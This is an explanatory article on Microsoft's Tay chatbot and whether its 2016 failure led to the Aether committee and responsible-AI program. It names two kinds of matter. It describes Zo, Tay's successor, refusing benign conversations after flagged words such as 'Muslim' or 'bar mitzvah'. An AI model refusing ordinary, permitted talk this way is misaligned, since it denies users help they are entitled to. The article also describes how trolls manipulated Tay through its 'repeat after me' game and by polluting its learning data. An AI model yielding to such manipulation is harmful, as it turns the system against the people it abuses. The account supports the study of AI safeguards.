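# The Tay chatbot and the origins of Microsoft's Aether committee and responsible-AI program

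## What went wrong with Tay, and how did Microsoft respond?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft later set up two bodies to deal with the ethics of AI. The researcher Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, co-founded the Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), an internal advisory group. The Office of Responsible AI writes and administers the company's internal AI rules. People connect both bodies with Tay partly because they came after it and partly because Microsoft executives have since called the chatbot a lesson. According to GeekWire, Smith's 2019 book uses Tay to argue for stronger AI safeguards.

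Both bodies work from Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

### From Xiaoice to Tay

Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to succeed, because many people had come to treat Xiaoice, the chatbot it released in China in 2014, as a companion. An article from Santa Clara University cites a New York Times report that young Chinese people turned to Xiaoice after a heartbreak or the loss of a job, and often told it they loved it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust* includes a passage by a Microsoft researcher, who wrote that many users confided in Xiaoice as they did in human friends.

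Figures for Xiaoice's audience vary. The BBC's *Tay* quotes Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, as saying it had about 40 million users. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported 40 million followers on the social network Weibo, 15 million of whom chatted with the bot. GeekWire's account of Smith's book gives six million. Xiaoice was popular by any of these counts, and Lee wrote that its success made the company wonder how a similar bot would do in a "radically different cultural environment".

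Vanian pointed out that Xiaoice learned language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to feed it abuse. Xiaoice's clean record was therefore weak evidence of how a bot that learned from strangers would fare on Twitter.

Microsoft's research and Bing search teams built Tay with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds. It ran on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the teams used anonymized public data to give Tay its initial grasp of language, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that they also used material by professional comedians. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

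Caroline Sinders (2016), a researcher who works on chatbots, explained the risk in that plan in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*. She wrote that developers usually train a chatbot to match many phrasings of a question to a small stock of answers, and that after launch each new exchange adds to the training. The frequency and kind of messages then shape the bot. If a large share of them are racist, users are in effect training it to be racist, unless the developers have set limits to counter that. This was her interpretation of how Tay worked, made from outside the company, and Microsoft has never published the design.

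### Sixteen hours on Twitter

The simplest way to make Tay say something vile was to ask it to, using its "repeat after me" game. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described a user who first tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied, in effect, that it didn't comment on such things, and the user then switched to the game. Many of the worst posts followed the same pattern. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and post a caption over it, and people soon sent it pictures of Hitler. Once it was clear that Tay would post nearly anything, word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in.

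The resulting posts included Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler, a call for genocide, racist slurs and a claim that George W. Bush was behind the September 11 attacks. Some targeted individual women. One insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already faced heavy online abuse during Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in the games industry.

Removing the "repeat after me" game would have prevented many of the day's bad posts, but Tay also produced some without it. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that Tay answered its reporter's mild remark about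 pop music with a line about rape.

Microsoft deleted the worst messages and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked users who had provoked them. The Washington Post noticed that Tay endorsed Gamergate but later answered questions about it with near-identical condemnations, which the newspaper took as a sign that staff had stepped in. Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets when it signed off shortly after midnight on Thursday.

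### What Microsoft confirmed and what others inferred

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first treated the trouble as a side effect of learning, saying that some responses were inappropriate and that it was making adjustments, in a statement reproduced in Mathew Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). A spokesperson then told reporters that some users had made a "coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (WGBH, 2016). Microsoft also described Tay as much as a social and cultural experiment as a technical one, according to the AFP story *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). By Friday, the company was calling the incident an attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

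Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was, and reporters at the BBC, Fortune and The Washington Post all noted the omission. The usual explanation is that users told Tay to "repeat after me". This is probably right, if incomplete, but it is inferred from the tweets. In a stronger version, Tay also absorbed the phrases it repeated and later used them unprompted. PCWorld presented this as something many people believed, while Quartz thought it unclear how much Tay had learned and how much users had dictated. When BuzzFeed News asked how Tay worked, Microsoft replied that this was "part of the special sauce", according to BuzzFeed's 2017 report on a later bot.

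Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Ingram and WGBH had both wrongly supposed early on that it had no filter for offensive terms. Sinders noticed that the bot also had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. She found no such preparation for Gamergate, rape or domestic violence, the topics that Twitter's harassers were most likely to raise.

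### Peter Lee's apology

Lee published his apology, "Learning from Tay's introduction", on Microsoft's official blog on 25 March. He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets and that they did not represent Microsoft or how it had designed Tay.

Lee also defended the team's preparation. He wrote that it had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. He said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, but did not make clear how much testing the team had done with hostile people trying to break the bot. He wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

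Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. He promised that the company would do everything possible to limit technical exploits, but warned that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. Future public experiments would proceed step by step and with great caution. He announced no committee or new review process. Two days was little time to plan one, so the omission is only weak evidence against a link between Tay and the bodies that came later, but the apology itself is not evidence for that link either.

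Five days later, Tay was back on Twitter. David Meyer reported in Fortune (2016) that the bot posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and sent the same sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had inadvertently put Tay online during testing. This time the cause was the company's own error rather than an attack.

### An attack or a design flaw?

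Lee's post described both an attack and an oversight, and people later disagreed about which of them explained the episode.

In comments in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016), the AI writer John Havens held users mainly responsible. He argued that people tease and test robots, and that how they do it reveals more about them than about any malfunction. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Matt Scherer observed that many press stories similarly gave the impression that Twitter had corrupted an innocent bot, and that people seemed readier to blame trolls for trolling than designers for failing to plan for them.

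Quinn, who had been a target of the bot's abuse, blamed the designers. She wrote that anyone who was not asking, in 2016, how a product could be used to hurt someone had failed. Sinders made the same argument at more length. She wrote that users always look for the point where a machine breaks, often just for fun, and that Twitter had a long history of harassment, especially of women. Hostile users were therefore normal on the platform Microsoft had chosen for its bot. In her view, if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw" and the maker's responsibility.

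Whether that is fair depends on how foreseeable the abuse was, and the critics had good evidence that it was foreseeable. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst interviewed in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, pointed to nearly two decades of similar online pranks, up to the public vote to name a British research ship Boaty McBoatface. Ingram had a closer precedent. In 2015, a year before Tay, Coca-Cola ran a Twitter bot that retweeted messages from fans, and the publisher Gawker used much the same trick as Tay's abusers to get it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

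Lauren Kunze, the chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, said in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt her company's bot Mitsuku in a similar way, but failed. Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything before the bot retained it for everyone. Kunze was promoting her own product, and she did not date the attempts. Still, this simple check would have blocked the way strangers are said to have taught Tay.

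Scherer was more sympathetic to developers than Quinn or Sinders. Rules of politeness vary with culture and situation, he wrote, so nobody can program all of them in advance, and limits that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. But he also saw problems with blaming the people a system learns from, since thousands may each contribute a little, some without meaning to or even knowing that a machine is observing them. He expected the law to eventually give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption.

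If Tay failed because users attacked it, Microsoft mainly needed better filters and quicker blocking, which a product team can supply by itself. If the design was at fault, Microsoft needed someone with the authority to hold back a product to ask before release who might misuse it. Microsoft's later Sensitive Uses review provides that kind of check by examining, before deployment, proposed AI uses that could cause serious harm.

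The design explanation fits the evidence better. The attack was real, but it took no skill and had precedents, and Lee himself conceded a failure of foresight. This does not show that Microsoft needed an ethics committee. Ingram reported that Azhar suggested a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days, all of which are ordinary product care. But Azhar also asked what would happen if a system that learned this way were bidding on the stock market or sorting hospital patients, and he thought developers needed to rethink their testing protocols before the stakes got that high.

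### Zo

Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, was a response to the attack. Microsoft released it on Kik in December 2016, nine months after Tay. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that Zo declined questions about Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter, and offered to discuss who invented the pickle.

Zo's filters missed some offensive replies. In 2017, during a conversation that had turned to healthcare, Zo's fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter called the Quran "very violent". Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had taken action. It had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, it said, which suggests that trolls were not the cause. Zo was built on Tay's technology, though Microsoft described it as a more evolved version, and its personality came from public conversations and some private chats.

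The filters also caught far too much. A Quartz writer who tested Zo for over a year, until mid-2018, found that it reacted to flagged words whatever the context. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes", but when the writer added "for being Muslim", it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but accepted a mention of plans to go to church. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation and kept refining the bot's boundaries, but declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah". Some of Zo's reactions softened soon after Quartz contacted the company.

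## Did Tay lead Microsoft to create the Aether committee?

Tay probably had some influence on the Aether committee, but there is little evidence that Microsoft founded the committee because of Tay. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the chatbot influenced the company's design principles for AI. Some journalists and researchers have gone further and traced the committee, or the wider responsible-AI program, to Tay. Neither of Aether's founders, Eric Horvitz and Brad Smith, appears to have said this publicly.

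### When Microsoft founded Aether

Microsoft and its staff have given both 2016 and 2017 as the year the Aether committee began. According to *Aether Committee*, a history on Eric Horvitz's website, he and Smith co-founded it in 2016, and an article from Microsoft's research arm gives the same year. Another Microsoft page dates the launch to 2017. Horvitz's history also describes 2017 as the committee's first year, and according to the notes to a podcast interview with him, TWIML's *AI and Society* (2021), Aether has advised the company since 2017.

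Microsoft announced the committee in London in July 2017, and a list of Microsoft's news posts dates the London announcements to the 12th. Reporters took the committee to be new. DatacenterDynamics wrote that the company was creating an advisory panel, and CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership* described it in the future tense. Soon afterwards, Microsoft's *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* (2017) described the panel as recently announced, with members from every division of the company.

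Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) says that Nadella published an essay in 2016 and spoke at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, "a few months later", and that Microsoft created Aether "that summer". Axios must mean the conference and summer of 2017, because the 2016 conference took place in March, before the essay.

The dates are consistent if Horvitz and Smith agreed on the committee late in 2016 and it began work the next year. Nadella's September 2016 interview with Quartz supports this. Asked what concrete steps Microsoft had taken since he began calling for transparent, ethical and accountable machines, Nadella talked about laying out principles for developers and making them think about their choices. He didn't mention a committee, though he would have had good reason to if one existed.

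On this reading, Microsoft founded Aether at least six months after Tay and announced it nearly sixteen months after Tay. Tay could still have been a reason for the committee, since large companies often take that long to set up a new body. But a lot else happened at Microsoft in those months, so the order of events is only weak evidence that Tay led to Aether.

### Nadella's design principles

Nadella was probably talking about design principles for AI before Tay failed. In March 2016 he told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that he wanted AI to help him as a human, and that this was "a design principle that I want Microsoft to stand for". Bloomberg said only that he made the remark earlier that month, but in the same weeks he also cited Tay as an example of how Microsoft might add emotional intelligence to its products. He is unlikely to have chosen that example after the bot became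 notorious for praising Hitler.

Nadella set out his principles more fully at Build on 30 March, a week after Tay's release. According to the transcript, Nadella and Myerson's *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), his two core ideas were that AI should add to human abilities and that companies should build trust into their technology through privacy, transparency and security. He also wanted technology to include more people and to get "the best of humanity, not the worst". He said this approach already guided work on products such as Skype's translator and the digital assistant Cortana. Microsoft also used it when it got things wrong, he said, and had quickly realized that Tay "was not up to this mark".

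In that speech, the principles were a standard that Tay had failed to meet. The NZ Herald reported that Microsoft was taking a principled approach "in the wake of" Tay's misbehavior, which is accurate about the timing but could suggest that Tay prompted the approach. Nadella's line about the best and worst of humanity sounds as if he had Tay in mind. He may have added it that week, or it may already have been in the speech.

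In June he expanded the speech into an essay for the online magazine Slate, which ASU News' *In the news* (2016) identifies as "The Partnership of the Future". MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reproduced its principles for AI. Nadella wrote that AI must:

- assist humanity and respect human autonomy;
- be transparent, so that people understand how it works;
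- increase efficiency without destroying people's dignity;
- protect privacy;
- have "algorithmic accountability", so that humans can undo unintended harm;
- guard against bias.

None of these mentions Tay. The fifth is the most relevant to the episode, because Nadella added that engineers must design for the unexpected as well as the expected. The others cover topics such as dangerous work, personal data and discrimination, which had little to do with what went wrong on Twitter.

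In the Quartz interview that September, Nadella first credited Tay with changing something. He said one of his "biggest learnings" from the chatbot was that AI had to withstand attacks. He compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. Tay's attackers had instead polluted the material the system learned from. He added that the episode had been a call to get "more grounded in the design principles we talked about". His examples were stronger accountability for algorithms and a clearer idea of quality assurance, including whether to test a bot on a different body of text before letting it learn from the public.

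Nadella made a similar point in 2017, at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*. Shepherd, in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, quotes him as saying that the episode "has really influenced our design principles". Nadella added that Microsoft needed to foresee such attacks, test its AI and make sure it did not lose control. Microsoft had already announced Aether, but Nadella did not mention it in the remarks Shepherd reported.

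Nadella is a strong witness on this question because he ran the company and, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans*, the new ethics panel was to report directly to him. He had some reason to present an embarrassing failure as a useful lesson, but his account was fairly consistent. He credited Tay with reinforcing principles Microsoft already had and with teaching its engineers about security and testing, but not with leading to a committee.

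Tay may still have contributed to Aether indirectly. CCS Insight reported in 2017 that the panel would write a guide to product development based on the principles in Nadella's essay. If Tay made Nadella take those principles more seriously, it may also have made him more willing to back a committee to apply them. According to a Microsoft document, the 2016 principles evolved into the six AI principles published in 2018, so any influence Tay had on the first set could have carried over to the second. This is the best case for Tay as a cause of Aether. Its weakness is that nobody has said how much the principles changed after Tay, or which of them would have been missing without it.

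### Smith and Horvitz

Smith has written about Tay, mainly as a story about differences between countries. In a passage from his 2019 book *Tools and Weapons* that Gadgets 360 quotes, he recalls getting an email on vacation from lawyers for the singer Taylor Swift, who objected that the name "Tay" was closely associated with their client. He writes that the name was only the start of the trouble, and that Tay taught Microsoft a lesson about cross-cultural norms as well as the need for stronger AI safeguards. He does not specify those safeguards or mention Aether in the quoted passage.

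In two long interviews about responsible AI, Smith mentioned neither Tay nor Aether. He told Microsoft Research (2020) that researchers led by Horvitz and Harry Shum, who then headed Microsoft's AI work, had developed the six AI principles jointly with his own part of the company. Asked what kept him up at night, he talked about biased policing, mass surveillance and governments using facial recognition to stop peaceful protests. He said a company that wanted to be responsible had to be able to refuse a sale. In *Carol Ann Browne* (2023), an episode of his podcast Tools and Weapons, he began his account of AI ethics in 2017 or 2018, when companies started to adopt principles.

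Microsoft's 2023 paper on how to govern AI starts in 2016 with Nadella's essay rather than with Tay. The company credits him with having "set us on a clear course" when he wrote that the debate should be about the values of the people and institutions creating the technology.

Horvitz has left Tay out as well. In the history on his website, he writes that Aether's purpose is to bring together experts in AI, ethics, law and policy from across Microsoft to recommend policies and practices. He describes the committee's working groups, early cases and later studies in some detail, but mentions no incident that led to it. In the slides for a 2022 lecture, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, he introduced Aether with a quotation from Nadella about making technological progress responsibly, then gave a programming assistant, synthetic voices and fake media as examples.

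It is hard to tell why Microsoft's executives have not credited Tay with leading to Aether, but embarrassment alone does not explain it. The company has an obvious motive for keeping its ethics committee apart from a chatbot that denied the Holocaust, and official histories tend to emphasize foresight over embarrassment. Yet Nadella and Smith have both called Tay a lesson, and Microsoft still teaches it in a training course, *Prepare for responsible AI*. The course calls Tay an early lesson in how people can exploit machine learning, one that "reinforced the need to anticipate misuse".

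### Who connects Tay with the committee?

Most of the people who have connected Tay to Aether were outside Microsoft. The most detailed account of this kind is a 2021 case study of Microsoft by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The summary in the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* begins with the "growth mindset", or willingness to learn from mistakes, that Nadella brought to the company when he became chief executive in 2014. In this account, Microsoft put that attitude into practice after Tay, when employees saw a chance to learn from the failure. Their effort led to the AI principles of 2018, and Microsoft built a governance structure that included Aether to apply those principles.

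According to Microsoft's own timeline, the Aether committee existed before the principles that the company adopted in 2018 and helped to write them, so Microsoft cannot have created it to carry them out. The World Economic Forum's summary is therefore a poor guide to how the committee began, though it may be right that Tay encouraged Microsoft to take AI ethics more seriously.

ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, from 2020, calls the chatbot a wake-up call for a company that had few internal processes to govern AI. But it also describes Nadella's Slate essay as the accepted origin of Microsoft's current policies, and Aether as an attempt to turn his ideals into something more tangible. Tay therefore matters in this account only if it prompted the essay. As evidence, ITPro notes that Nadella wrote the essay about three months after Tay, but it doesn't mention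 that he had already set out much of the same thinking at Build.

ITPro also interviewed Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI and, according to Horvitz, formerly Aether's chief counsel. She was well placed to confirm the link. The article quotes her at length on her office's work, on humility and on explaining the limits of Microsoft's technology to customers, but she doesn't name Tay in any of the quotations.

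The boldest claim is that Microsoft set up its responsible-AI department as a result of Tay. It appears in CTech's *Bird's eye view*, a 2023 interview with Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft. The reporter added it after quoting Bird, who called Tay "a very important learning experience in the company". Bird is not quoted as making the claim herself, and it concerns the department rather than Aether. She may also not know the whole period firsthand, because she spent a year and a half at Facebook between 2017 and 2019.

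Other writers have told the story of Aether's origins without Tay. In *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), the management scholar Thomas Davenport begins with Nadella's 2016 speech and essay, then says that Horvitz and Smith formed Aether the next year. He mentions Tay only later, saying it "no doubt" prompted Microsoft's guidelines for building responsible chatbots. Axios's account also moves from Nadella's essay to a speech and then to Aether.

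The table sets out what each of them credited to Tay and how they explained the committee.

| Who, and when | Part in founding Aether | What they credit to Tay | How they explain Aether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella to Quartz, 2016 | Chief executive | Firmer grounding in design principles; lessons about attacks and testing | No explanation |
| Nadella, in Shepherd's report, 2017 | Chief executive | Influence on design principles | No explanation |
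| Smith's book, as quoted by Gadgets 360, 2019 | Co-founder | A lesson in the need for safeguards | No explanation in the passage |
| Horvitz, on his website, undated | Co-founder | Nothing | A way to pool expertise from across Microsoft |
| MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019 | None | Guidelines for chatbots | A sequel to Nadella's speech and essay |
| Axios, 2019 | None | Nothing | A sequel to Nadella's essay and a later speech |
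| ITPro, 2020 | None | A wake-up call | A way to make Nadella's ideals concrete |
| World Economic Forum, on a 2021 study | None | The AI principles and the governance built on them | A way to apply the principles |
| Bird to CTech, 2023 | None known | An important learning experience | No explanation |
| The CTech reporter, 2023 | None | The responsible-AI department | No explanation |

The executives who have credited Tay with other results did not say it led to Aether, and Horvitz did not mention Tay when he explained why Aether was created. The claim that Tay led to Aether comes from people who were not present when Microsoft created the committee. Some may have heard it from Microsoft staff, but none quotes anyone saying it.

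### Other reasons for a committee

Horvitz was working on the social effects of AI before Tay. The TWIML interview covers his time as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, and a study of AI's future and its ethical implications from around 2009, seven years before the chatbot. With this history, he did not need a scandal to think of an ethics committee, though one might have helped him persuade colleagues.

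Horvitz was also building a similar body outside the company, the Partnership on AI. Microsoft was a founding member, and Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and others also use the group to discuss the ethical use of AI. Horvitz was already its founding co-chair by the time Microsoft announced Aether. CCS Insight described the London announcements as building on the principles that Microsoft had laid down in the Partnership. Having publicly joined such a group, Microsoft would have found it awkward to have no internal body for the same questions.

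Microsoft was meanwhile putting AI into far more of its products. Nadella told an audience in September 2016 that he wanted it in every part of the business. Shum took charge of a new AI and research group that autumn, and by July 2017 it had some 7,500 people, according to Xconomy. With so many teams building AI and facing the same questions about privacy, bias and misuse, a committee drawn from every division was a natural way to handle them. The link between this expansion and the committee is inferred from the timing, as the link to Tay largely is, but the expansion better explains why the committee drew from every division.

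DatacenterDynamics linked the creation of Aether to worries among consumers, rights groups and scientists about the rapid progress of AI. Tay had surely added to those worries, but so had many other things, and the report did not single out any incident.

These explanations do not rule out Tay's influence. Nadella could have written his essay partly because of Tay, and Horvitz and Smith could have found their colleagues more receptive after it. But Microsoft would probably have founded a committee like Aether even if Tay had never gone online. Horvitz had the interest, Nadella had already begun to set out principles, and the company was about to put AI into almost everything it sold. According to Axios, Google also had an internal committee to advise on AI issues, and Google had not released a chatbot like Tay. The comparison is loose because Axios does not say when or why Google formed its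 committee.

The committee was also an odd response to the lessons Nadella said he had learned, since product teams could have handled attacks and testing themselves. Chatbot guidelines like those Davenport mentioned fit those lessons much better. If Tay hastened Aether, it most likely did so by making senior people more willing to listen to Horvitz and Smith. An email or memo from late 2016 could show whether that happened, but Microsoft has not published one.

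## What did the Aether committee and the Office of Responsible AI do?

The Aether committee advised Microsoft's leaders on the ethics of AI and, in its first years, also reviewed risky projects. In 2019 the Office of Responsible AI took over the reviews and began setting binding rules for product teams. Aether kept its advisory role and focused on new technologies. Nearly all the public information about this work comes from Microsoft or Horvitz, so it is better evidence of how the company designed the two bodies than of how often their views prevailed.

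### Aether's members and working groups

Aether's members, drawn from across the company, did much of their work in six working groups. According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a summary from 2020, these covered:

- sensitive uses of AI;
- bias and fairness;
- intelligibility, or how well people can understand an AI system's reasoning;
- reliability and safety;
- interaction between people and AI;
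- good engineering practice.

The groups wrote guidance for product teams and built software tools, including Fairlearn and InterpretML. Developers use Fairlearn to find and reduce bias in a model, and InterpretML to examine how a model reaches its results.

According to Eric Horvitz's website, Aether's sensitive-uses group took new or difficult cases to the full committee for discussion. If questions remained, Aether sent Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team a summary of the case, often with several options and their trade-offs. The leadership team had the final say on the most sensitive and novel cases, according to Microsoft's training material.

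### What changed in 2019

Horvitz writes that Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and handed over several of its functions, including the case reviews. That date is better supported than the 2018 date in ITPro's 2020 article, because Horvitz chaired Aether at the time and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* dates the first Responsible AI Standard to 2019 and counts reviewed cases from that year. ITPro may have confused the office's founding with Microsoft's adoption of its six AI principles in 2018.

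The Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules, helps staff and customers adopt them, manages the review of sensitive cases, and works on public policy, including new laws and standards. It relies on a network of "Responsible AI Champs", employees whose managers nominate them from engineering and sales teams. Champs advise colleagues and pass on difficult cases in addition to their full-time jobs. Microsoft wants Champs to inform decision-makers rather than police them. Champs know their teams' projects well, but they may be reluctant to slow those projects down.

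### How the Sensitive Uses review works

An Aether working group proposed the criteria for the Sensitive Uses review in 2017, and Horvitz writes that they have changed little since. A project needs a review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of:

1. causing someone significant physical or psychological injury;
2. harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as their immigration status or their access to credit, work, housing or healthcare;
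3. restricting or undermining human rights, including privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination.

Because the criteria cover misuse, a team cannot avoid a review by arguing that its product is harmless when people use it as intended.

Microsoft's training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains the process through a request from an unnamed law enforcement agency. The agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

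An employee reported the three uses through a central online tool, which forwards each case to a local champ. The champ worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer to assess the risks. Champs also look for past decisions on similar cases, which can settle a new one. The reviewers decided that all three uses needed more expertise and sent them to Aether's Sensitive Uses working group. A harder case could have gone on to the full committee and then to the Senior Leadership Team.

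The working group judged each use separately. It declined to support face recognition at traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough and its mistakes could cause serious harm, such as police arresting the wrong person. Microsoft cites research showing that AI is more likely to misidentify women and minorities. The agency dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problems.

For the two prison uses, the group allowed a trial version with conditions. People had to keep control of the system, and the agency had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft and come back before using the technology for anything else. This example shows that a review could lead Microsoft to lose business, though the company chose the example for teaching and it may not be typical. In other cases, reviewers may ask for technical changes or a narrower project.

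The course appears to describe an older arrangement, because Horvitz writes that the Office of Responsible AI now runs the reviews. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a dedicated team with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science. A Sensitive Uses Panel of other specialists helps with complex questions. The team's requirements often go beyond the company's general rules.

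### Would a review have stopped Tay?

Microsoft does not appear to have published an assessment of Tay against these criteria, so whether they would have applied is a matter of judgment.

The second criterion almost certainly would not have applied, because Tay made no decisions about anyone's legal status, job or access to services. The third probably would not have applied either. Tay's racist posts were an affront to human dignity and equality, but it is hard to argue that they stopped people from exercising their rights.

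The risk of psychological injury fits Tay best. Tay talked directly to young people, and some of its posts insulted individual women. A reviewer who knew Twitter could reasonably have predicted such insults.

Tay arguably qualified for a review, but the process might well have missed it, because someone would have had to report Tay first. Its developers thought they were making an entertaining companion, and Lee admitted that they had overlooked this kind of attack. They could easily have decided that none of the criteria applied.

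A review that included hands-on testing by people trying to break the bot would almost certainly have caught the "repeat after me" exploit, because using it took no skill. A committee discussion alone might have raised the risk of harassment and led to better filters without anyone noticing the exploit.

Microsoft's more recent reviews do include such testing. In its review of Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its AI assistant released in 2024, the company used red teams, or testers who act as attackers. Microsoft says that red teams from inside and outside the company tried to get harmful responses from both the underlying model and the finished product. The developers then ran more test conversations, including hostile ones written by an AI model, and had people check the results. One resulting safeguard stops the assistant from speaking in a voice too different from those it offers, so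 that it cannot easily mimic a real person.

Microsoft also now leaves less to each team's judgment. Employees who want to release a generative AI product answer a few short factual questions, and their answers determine which requirements apply. A newer Sensitive Interactions Policy covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them. Under these rules, a chatbot like Tay would probably face a review even if its developers saw no danger in it.

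### Studies and limits on products

Aether also examined new technologies before Microsoft released them. In its Laser studies, experts from several teams spend weeks or months studying one technology and report to senior leadership.

The best-documented study is of GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code for programmers. In his 2022 slides, Horvitz listed the risks that Aether found:

- security vulnerabilities, including the chance that attackers could use the tool to produce malware at scale;
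- programmers relying on it too much;
- leaks of information;
- offensive content.

Aether made more than 30 requests as a result. According to the slides, the study led to new safety features and intensive monitoring. The slides do not show how many of the requests the product team carried out.

Much less is public about Aether's study of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft later used in its products. Horvitz's website says only that the group studied a pre-release version and gave product teams guidance months before the model became generally available. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft changed because of them.

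Aether warned that Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that creates a realistic synthetic voice from a small number of recordings, could enable new kinds of fraud and impersonation. After a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft restricted access to the service. Customers had to apply, let Microsoft review their plans, and commit to following its AI principles.

Aether's work on media provenance had the widest reach. In 2019 a project team looked for ways to deal with fake images, audio and video. Horvitz reported that the team expected AI methods for detecting fakes to fail. The team worked instead on technology that certifies where a piece of media came from and how people have changed it.

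This work led to Project Origin, a collaboration with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The New York Times. It later contributed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which published an open technical standard in January 2022. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the coalition now includes more than 100 companies, and Microsoft uses its standard to label AI-generated content. Adobe, Intel and others also helped develop C2PA, so Aether deserves only part of the credit.

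### The sales Microsoft gave up

In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that Aether had "teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", GeekWire reported. Other sales had gone ahead with written limits, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition. Horvitz did not identify the customers or the applications. When GeekWire asked about his comments, Microsoft replied with a general statement about Aether's purpose.

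CIO Dive later added a clarification that it had updated its report on the speech to reflect Horvitz's comments on the company's ethical stance, but it did not specify what it had changed. The updated version says that Microsoft had ended sales to "potential customers" that violated its human rights commitments, which suggests that the company turned down new deals rather than canceling existing contracts. Horvitz's website also refers to declining or limiting "specific customer engagements". The claim is plausible, and the face-recognition case fits it, but nobody outside Microsoft can check whether the sales were significant.

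At the same event, Horvitz called Tay "a great example of things going awry". GeekWire reported the remark in a passage about AI systems that monitor their own performance, and did not quote him linking Tay to Aether.

### The Responsible AI Standard

The Responsible AI Standard applies to Microsoft's AI development in general, while only some projects need a Sensitive Uses review. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the Standard with help from Aether's experts, and Microsoft published a revised version in 2022. The table follows Horvitz's 2022 outline.

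| AI principle | What product teams had to address |
|---|---|
| Accountability | The system's likely impact, serious harms, fitness for purpose, data management and human control |
| Transparency | Whether people can understand the system, what they need to know about it, and whether they know they are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | Quality of service, the allocation of resources and opportunities, and stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups of people |
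| Reliability and safety | Guidance on safe use, responses to failures, and continued monitoring |
| Privacy and security | Microsoft's existing security policy |
| Inclusiveness | Microsoft's existing accessibility requirements |

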